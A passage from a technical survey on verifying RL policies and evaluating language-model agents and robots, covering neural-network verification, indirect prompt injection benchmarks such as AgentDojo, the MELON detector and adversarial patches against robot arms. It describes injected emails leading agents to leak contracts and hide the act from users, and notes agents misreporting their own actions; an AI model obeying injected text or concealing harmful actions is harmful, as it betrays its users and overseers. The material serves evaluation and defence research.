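A list of forbidden actions avoids both errors, but sometimes no policy can satisfy it. If B(s) at the obstacle contains an image of open floor, no policy can always go straight on open floor and never go straight at the obstacle. The verifier will find a counterexample that retraining will not remove, so the engineer needs a better sensor or a different rule.

### From input ranges to output ranges

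Many networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Given a range for each input, a verifier can compute a range for each sum, then for each ReLU, and so on up to the outputs. These ranges always contain the true outputs but may be too wide. Suppose a network adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for an x between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the computed range for the total is 0 to 2. But the two terms are never both positive, so the total never exceeds 1.

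Linear bounds keep track of such connections. If the input z of a ReLU can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

u/(u−l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u−l) · (z − l)

In the example, the first term is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives an upper bound of exactly 1. In larger networks the bound is usually still somewhat loose, and the verifier can split the problem into cases, such as z ≥ 0 and z < 0, and bound each one separately. With n undecided units there may be 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

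For the cart at the obstacle, suppose a verifier finds these ranges over all images in B(s):

| Action | Output on the clean image | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| Straight | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Right | 3 | 1 | 8 |

The ranges for left and right overlap, so the verifier cannot prove action stability from them. But left always scores at least 6 and straight at most 2, which proves that the cart never goes straight. The overlap doesn't prove that some image makes the cart go right, because left may fall to 6 on one image while right rises to 8 on another. Bounding the difference between the two outputs may show whether the action is stable. If left exceeds right by at least 0.5 on every image, it is.

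In some settings, including one in Pong, Zhang and colleagues proved that an attacker could not change any of a DQN's actions in the tested runs, and so could not change the runs or their returns. The proof covers only the states in those runs. For continuous actions, they instead bound how much the action can change. This limits the loss in value only through the loose total variation bound given earlier.

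### Forbidden and required advice for aircraft

Katz and colleagues applied their verifier, Reluplex, to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had stored its decisions in a table of over 2 GB. Because aircraft hardware has little memory, they also trained 45 small networks, less than 3 MB in total, as a possible replacement. Each network receives the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The lowest score marks the best advice.

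The table shows five of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested.

| Situation | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and approaching | "clear of conflict" is never the best advice | proved for all 42 networks tested |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | "strong right" is always the best advice | proved for the one network tested |
| Large vertical separation | a strong turn is never the best advice | no answer within the time limit |
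| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | the best advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | counterexample |
| Intruder distant and much slower | "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | proved for one network, counterexamples for 35 |

In the fourth row, the counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, a fault to be fixed by retraining. In the fifth, Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the mistake was in the property rather than the network. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so one that has just advised a turn may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away.

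Reluplex also checked action stability around five arbitrary inputs of one network. At three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in each input value altered the advice. At the other two, the largest change that was safe in this sense was between 0.025 and 0.05. One of these proofs took four hours. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so there is a small possibility that rounding errors make any of its proofs wrong.

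The ten properties cover only selected regions of the input space. A network could satisfy all of them and still give bad advice elsewhere, or issue a series of permitted turns that ends in a collision. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) still uses the ACAS Xu networks as a benchmark.

### The action with the best guaranteed value

A forbidden set treats all the remaining actions alike. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use output bounds to rank actions while the agent is running. For an observation o, their agent takes

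a* = argmax over a of Q_L(o, a)

where Q_L(o, a) is a lower bound on the network's value for a over all states within a distance ε of o. Sun and Zheng later used the same worst-case rule, described in an earlier section.

Suppose the ranges in the cart's table hold for every state that could have produced the current image. The rule picks left, which is worth at least 6. No other action is worth more than 8 in any of those states, so going left loses at most 2. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also bounds the loss relative to the action the agent would take if it knew the true state.

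Lütjens and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot that has to avoid a pedestrian while noise or an attacker shifts the pedestrian's observed position. The rule reduced collisions, and choosing an action took about 20 milliseconds. But with ε above about 0.1, the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. They suggest that the larger range included states far from the training data, where the network's values were inaccurate. In a pole-balancing task, noise cut an ordinary DQN's score from 199 to 141, and the rule raised it to 180.

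The guarantee concerns the network's values, which Lütjens and colleagues assume equal Q* after training. If the cart's network wrongly assigned a value of 12 to going straight on every permitted image, the rule would choose straight and the calculated loss would be zero.

### Guarantees from averaging over noise

Bounding every unit of a large network is slow or imprecise. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, instead add random noise to the observation many times and average the network's action values. The averages can change only slowly with the observation, because the noisy versions of two similar observations largely overlap. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let q₁ and q₂ be the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that follows the averages then keeps its action under every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

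r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For the cart, suppose σ is 0.1 and the averages are 9 for left, 3 for right and 1 for straight, on a scale from 0 to 10. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.3) is −0.52, r is 0.09. Using the value for straight instead of the value for right gives 0.13. If the perturbation is smaller than 0.09, the cart always goes left. Between 0.09 and 0.13, it may go left or right but never straight.

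The guarantee applies to the averaged policy, not the original one. It holds only with a chosen statistical confidence, because the averages come from samples.

In a deterministic environment, Wu and colleagues use these limits to guarantee a return:

1. From the starting state, list every action that a perturbation of size ε might induce.
2. Simulate each of these actions, and repeat the first step in every state that results.
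3. Take the lowest return among all the runs.

No attacker limited to ε can push the return below this number, and a harmless detour no longer counts against the policy. But there can be too many runs to search. If two actions are possible at each of 50 steps, there are about 10¹⁵ runs, so the search is practical only if few states are vulnerable or many branches can be skipped.

A second method needs no search. It adds noise to every observation in an episode of H steps and records how the returns vary without an attack. The median return under attack is then at least the p-th percentile of these returns, where

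p = Φ(−ε·√H/σ)

If ε is a tenth of σ, the guarantee for a 100-step episode is the 16th percentile of runs. It falls to the 2nd percentile at 400 steps, and to the worst run in about 3.5 million at 2,500 steps.

Wu and colleagues applied their methods to policies from nine training algorithms in four environments. For the most robust Freeway policies, the guaranteed return often equalled the return under a gradient attack, so no higher guarantee was possible. On Pong, the search gave a nonzero guarantee only for a small range of perturbation sizes. Some policies that did equally well under attack had very different guarantees.

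### Exact worst-case probabilities

If a task is small enough to write out as a finite MDP, a program called a probabilistic model checker can compute the probability of an event, such as a collision within 100 steps. Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, use one to find the strongest attack on a fixed policy. In every reachable state, they run the policy on all permitted observations and collect the actions it takes:

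Ω(s) = { π(ŝ) : ŝ in B(s) }

The attacker can induce exactly these actions, and the model checker finds the choice in each state that makes a given event most likely. The attacker's decision problem is the same as when minimizing return, except that the attacker now maximizes the probability of the event. The event can be a sequence, such as a taxi visiting the petrol station and later running out of fuel.

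Model checking can reveal failures that testing with a gradient attack misses. In a taxi task, the policy never ran out of fuel with a passenger on board without an attack, and a gradient attack on the whole observation didn't change that. An attack that Gross and colleagues designed to cause such events altered only the fuel reading, by up to two units, and raised the probability to 0.25. Model checking showed that the best attack on the same reading would succeed every time. In a stock-trading task, the gradient attack never caused bankruptcy, but the best attack on a single price reading caused it with probability 0.81.

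Each of these calculations took about a minute or less on a laptop processor. However, the program has to keep in memory every state that any attack can reach, which rules out large tasks. The calculations also covered only attacks on one number in the observation at a time.

### Closed-loop proofs in 2026

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so no program can list its states. Verifiers instead follow a whole region of states through time:

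1. Start with a box that contains all possible starting states.
2. Bound the controller's outputs over the box.
3. Use the equations of motion to bound where the system can go next, and enclose the result in a new box.
4. Check the new box against the unsafe states, and repeat.

A recurring competition compares tools for such proofs, and Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) published its latest results in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. In *Closing the Loop* (September 2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett compared their new tool, CLIPPER, with five others on the competition's 12 problems from 2025. Each problem requires every run to reach a goal region and avoid the unsafe states. The table gives the time in seconds that CLIPPER and the next best tool, CORA, needed for a proof.

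| System | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | no proof |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no proof | no proof |

Four of the 12 specifications were false for the discrete-time versions of the systems. CLIPPER proved six of the other eight, for systems with at most six state variables. It also computed the reachable states of an airplane with 12 variables, but the airplane's specification was one of the four false ones. None of the six tools could prove the quadrotor or docking specifications.

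The number of steps matters as much as the number of variables. Suppose the cart starts somewhere within a width of 10 cm and stays in its lane, but each step makes the computed box 5% wider than it should be. After 50 steps the box is 1.15 m wide, and after 100 steps it is 13 m wide. It then overlaps the shelves on both sides, so the verifier can't prove that the cart avoids them, even though the cart never leaves its lane. CLIPPER slows this growth by tracking how later states depend on earlier ones and by splitting boxes. Splitting takes much more computation as variables are added, because halving every side turns one box into 16 with four variables and into 4,096 with 12.

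*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists producing correct and useful models of the environment as a current challenge for verifying reinforcement learning. A proof for the cart would not cover a wet floor that the cart's equations of motion leave out. The tools in this comparison also check the state only at each time step, so they could miss a collision between two steps.

These proofs do not cover observation attacks either. In Akinwande and colleagues' formulation, a disturbance can push the system off course, but the controller always receives the true state. To include an attacker, the verifier would have to bound the controller's outputs over every observation in B(s) at each step, which would make all the later boxes wider. If the controller used camera images, the verifier would also need a model of what the camera shows in each state.

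## Language-model agents and instruction-following robots

A language-model agent is a policy whose observations and actions are mostly text. A user writes a request such as "pay this bill", and the agent calls tools, which are programs that read email, move money or edit files. It reads what they return and calls more tools until it has finished. In an indirect prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read.

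Two difficulties carry over from classical policies. A step can have more than one correct action, since an agent can open a bill directly or search for it first, and *DynSTEER* (2026) notes that scoring an agent against one reference path penalizes legitimate alternatives. Harm can also build up over many steps. Unlike a classical policy's task, however, a user's request comes without a reward function, so there is no agreed Q* even in principle. The evaluator has to judge actions against what the user wanted, and often has to infer that from a sentence or two.

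### Scoring by end state

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, replaced the missing reward with two short programs for each test. A test pairs a user's task, such as counting the day's appointments, with an attacker's goal, such as emailing a security code to an outside address. One program inspects the agent's answer and the changes to a simulated mailbox, calendar or bank account, and decides whether the agent did the user's task. The other decides whether the attacker's goal was reached. This gives three scores:

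- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

One program would not be enough to score an agent, because the agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's, or neither. AgentDojo also stores a correct sequence of tool calls for each task, but uses it to place injections where the agent will read them, not to score the agent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided language-model judges because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

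The first version of AgentDojo had 97 user tasks and 629 attacked cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it now has over 900 combinations. In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably partly because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even after accepting it. AgentDojo therefore also runs each attacker's goal as an ordinary request to check whether it is achievable.

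### A harmless detour and a hidden leak

Suppose a user asks an agent to tell Dana the date of a contract meeting. Without an attack, the agent finds the invitation and emails Dana the date. An attacker then adds a message to the mailbox, and the agent might respond in either of these ways:

| Run | Tool calls | Same calls as without the attack? | Final mailbox correct? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
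| Detour | find the invitation, check the calendar, email Dana | no | yes | none |
| Leak | find the invitation, email the contract to an outsider, delete the sent copy, email Dana | no | yes | contract leaked |

A test for changed actions counts both runs as successful attacks, so the detour is a false alarm. Both runs pass if the test checks only the final mailbox, which means it misses the leak. The designer could add a log of outgoing mail that the agent can't edit, but the test would then use a record of actions as well as the end state.

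### Scoring the whole record

Several newer benchmarks use such records. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, collect the agent's tool calls, the logs of the services it used, and a snapshot of the final environment. They score each of 300 tasks with

score = safety × (α · completion + β · robustness)

where α + β = 1 and robustness measures recovery from tool errors. In 86 tasks, the designers list forbidden actions, and a single match sets safety, and therefore the whole score, to 0. A rule against emailing contracts to outsiders would catch the leak even after the agent deleted the sent copy. A plain language-model judge that did not audit the execution missed 44% of the safety violations that the full method found. This figure treats the full method's own findings as the truth, so it says nothing about violations that both missed.

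Violations also occur without an attacker. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that mainly scores results. They used a model to judge whether each agent followed company policy, described that policy correctly, reported data accurately, and did what it said it had done. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes violated these or related requirements. An attack study that scores whole records therefore needs to subtract the violations that occur in runs without an attack. Cao and colleagues also reviewed 131 cases by hand and found faults in the benchmark itself, including task definitions that left out legitimate ways to complete the task.

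*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which a successful attack usually had to make the agent both take a harmful action and conceal it from the user. In one scenario, the attack must make an agent sorting email mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program checks the tool calls, and in most scenarios a model also judges whether the final reply conceals the harmful action. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates leave out runs in which the agent did the harm but admitted it. They also understate the risk from a persistent attacker, since 100 independent attempts at 0.5% each would have a 39% chance of at least one success.

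### Nearly correct actions

Even a perfect check of whether the attacker's goal was achieved covers only that goal. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacker goals that closely resemble the user's request. If the user wants a recurring payment of 50 starting on 1 April, the attacker might ask for a start date of 2 April or a payment of 51. The table gives the percentage of AgentDojo cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

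| Model | AgentDojo's own goals | Nearly correct action | Related harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5 | 10.9 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 | 16.4 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3 | 32.4 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9 | 32.2 | 8.3 |

The first column is not fully comparable with the others because AgentDojo's own goals require a particular change in the environment, whereas most of the new goals require only a matching tool call. But the gap also appears in tasks such as answering questions from a document, where a model judged both kinds of attack and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 0.4% to 33.0%.

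Gong and colleagues had to make sure that their "incorrect" actions were in fact incorrect. For agents, they kept any proposed action that matched none of the remaining steps in the reference solution, which is close to treating any action that differs from the reference as wrong. Human reviewers confirmed 98% of a sample of 150, so the method worked here, but it would probably work less well for open-ended requests with many good solutions.

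### Errors of model judges

Evaluators often use a language model to judge what a program can't easily check. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with a memory, shows how much this can distort results. It compared Claude Sonnet 3.5's verdicts with a human's on 855 answers. The model missed only 2 of 177 unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 112 of 678 safe ones, so it rated 34% of the answers unsafe, compared with the human's 21%. The distortion is worse for safer agents. With the same error rates, an agent that gave unsafe answers 2% of the time would appear to give them 18% of the time.

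Correcting for a judge's known error rates isn't straightforward, because they depend on what the judge reads. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that these error rates cannot in general be carried over from one agent to another. In the memory study, for example, the same judge wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe answers when the agents used their memory, but only 4.5% when they answered without it.

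Model judges and fixed rules both make mistakes. For agents that use websites, *AgentRewardBench* (2025) found that, for every model judge, at least 30% of the runs marked as successful had failed. The benchmarks' own rules marked some successful runs as failures, for example by accepting only the exact answer "Acadia National Park". According to *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), such rules recognized only 56% of the real successes. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses programs to detect violations that show up directly in tool calls or state changes, and a model for cases that require interpreting the request. It counts only actions that the agent carried out, not ones it proposed or that a safeguard blocked.

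Even people sometimes disagree about whether a record is safe. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of human reviewers gave the same safety verdict on 80% of 160 complete records. GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, matched the human verdict in 85% of the cases where the two reviewers agreed. The other 20% of records had no agreed human verdict to compare with the judge's.

Scoring whole records could also encourage agents to write careful-sounding plans that impress a judge. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) discusses this objection and recommends scoring observable behaviour, such as whether an agent repairs an actual fault.

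### Comparing actions with and without the request

A defender needs to recognize a wrong action before the agent carries it out. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, do this by running the agent twice. The method works as follows:

1. The agent reads the tool outputs and proposes its next tool calls.
2. A second run receives the same outputs, but a neutral instruction replaces the user's request. The instruction is to summarize the content and follow any instructions in it.
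3. The detector stores the second run's tool calls and compares them with those proposed in the first.
4. If two calls are similar enough, it stops the agent.

The assumption is that a legitimate action depends on the user's request, while an action induced by an attacker depends mainly on the injected text. This reverses the action-change test for classical policies, because the detector flags an action that stays the same. In the email example, the second run would also send the contract to the outsider, so the detector would stop the leak. It would probably allow the harmless calendar check, since the neutral instruction doesn't call for one.

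On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the detector reduced the success rate of the strongest of four attacks from 51% to 1%. Utility under that attack also fell, from 54% to 33%, because the detector ends the run when it finds a match. Without an attack, it raised a false alarm on 9 of 97 tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow outside instructions, as in "do all the tasks on my TODO list". These alarms may point to real security risks, as Zhu and colleagues argue, but the user had asked for the flagged actions. *AgentDyn* (Li and Wen, 2026) includes helpful third-party instructions in its 60 tasks, which makes the detector's assumption less likely to hold.

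The detector also misses attacks that work without a tool call. In 73% of 66 missed cases, the attacker wanted the agent to write something to the user, such as a recommendation to buy something expensive. The detector might also miss a wrong date in the email to Dana, because it compares only the recipients of emails.

### When the request leaves the action open

The TODO list example shows why the user's intent is an uncertain standard. If the list contains "pay Sam 50", the user may want the payment, or an attacker may have added the line. The request and the tool call are identical in both cases, and only the origin of the line differs.

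Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, measured how the precision of a request affects attacks. They sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by hand and attacked an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older model, without any defence:

| What the request specifies | Example | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Action and all details | change my address to the one given here | 43.3% |
| Action, but not all details | pay the bill in this file | 63.9% |
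| Neither | do everything on my TODO list | 87.5% |

The tasks also differ in other ways, so the precision of the request may not explain the whole difference. But when a user lets a document determine what the agent does, an injected instruction can look just like part of the task. A benchmark's designer can score the run because they know which line the attacker wrote, but a deployed agent has to decide whether to follow the instruction without knowing that, perhaps by asking the user before it pays anyone.

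### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models receive a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the can", and output movements for a robot. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked one such model, OpenVLA, in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. OpenVLA controls a robot arm with seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. It divides the range of each number into 256 steps and picks one, as a classifier picks a label. Neighbouring steps differ by only about 0.007, so an attack can produce a "wrong" label that has almost no physical effect.

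Wang and colleagues therefore designed attacks that target movements instead of labels. One maximizes the action discrepancy by pushing each number towards whichever end of its range is farther from the recorded correct action. Another turns the arm away from its intended direction. A third, targeted attack steers chosen numbers to a fixed value. The tests used zero, which stops movement along the corresponding axes. All three attacks place a small coloured patch in the camera's view.

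The table gives results for attacks on the three position numbers in simulation. The discrepancy is the average deviation from the recorded action, as a percentage of the largest possible deviation.

| Attack | Discrepancy | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.5% |
| Random patch | – | 28.3% |
| Away from the recorded label | 11.4% | 99.5% |
| Away from the intended direction | 14.5% | 89.7% |
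| Largest discrepancy | 17.9% | 100% |
| Steering to zero movement | – | 100% |

The attack on direction changed the actions more than the attack on labels but caused fewer failures. The failure rate also depends on which movement the attacker disturbs. Steering one of the rotation numbers to zero caused 67.6% of tasks to fail (only 37.4% in one group of tasks), while steering any single position number to zero caused over 99% to fail. Wang and colleagues explain that many tasks don't depend on that rotation. The arm can succeed at several angles, just as the warehouse cart can pass an obstacle on either side.

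The patch that maximized discrepancy succeeded in over 43% of attempts on a real robot arm. In a newer paper, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed a sphere with a specially designed surface in the robot's view. The sphere reduced the average task success of two other models, Pi0 and RDT, by 31.2% to 39.9%.

Task failure is a better measure of harm than discrepancy, but it does not measure whether a targeted attack produced the movement the attacker wanted. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, a task also counts as failed when the robot runs out of time, so a slow robot and a dangerous one can receive the same score.

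### Finding detours without knowing the best route

A robot may also complete its task by a needlessly long route. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, look for such routes with metamorphic tests like those described earlier. They change the original task in a way that should not make it shorter, and report a violation if the agent then needs fewer steps. There are four kinds of change:

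- The agent heads for a different object during the first quarter of the run.
- The tester replaces one action in the middle of the run with an unrelated one.
- The camera's field of view becomes narrower.
- The lighting or the materials in the room change.

In one case, an agent took 367 steps to find a toilet in a simulated home. When the tester added an intermediate goal, it took 113. Across four navigation models, an average of 31.9% of the tests revealed a violation.

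As with the seed-bugs of Eniser and colleagues, a violation proves that a shorter route existed, but not that the agent chose badly given what it knew. These agents have to search for their targets, and a forced detour may lead straight to one. A detour can also reveal useful information. Wu and colleagues explain that in one violation, the detour let the agent see more of the home early on, which helped it plan a shorter route.

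The lighting tests may reveal a different kind of fault. In one, dimmer light made a bed stand out, and the route shrank from 149 steps to 44. The agent had failed to recognize the bed when it first entered the room, so the engineer should improve its vision before its route planning. To test the search strategy itself, one could place the target in many positions and compare the average number of steps with and without the detour. A detour that shortens the search on average suggests a poor strategy, while one that helps only for some positions may have helped by chance.
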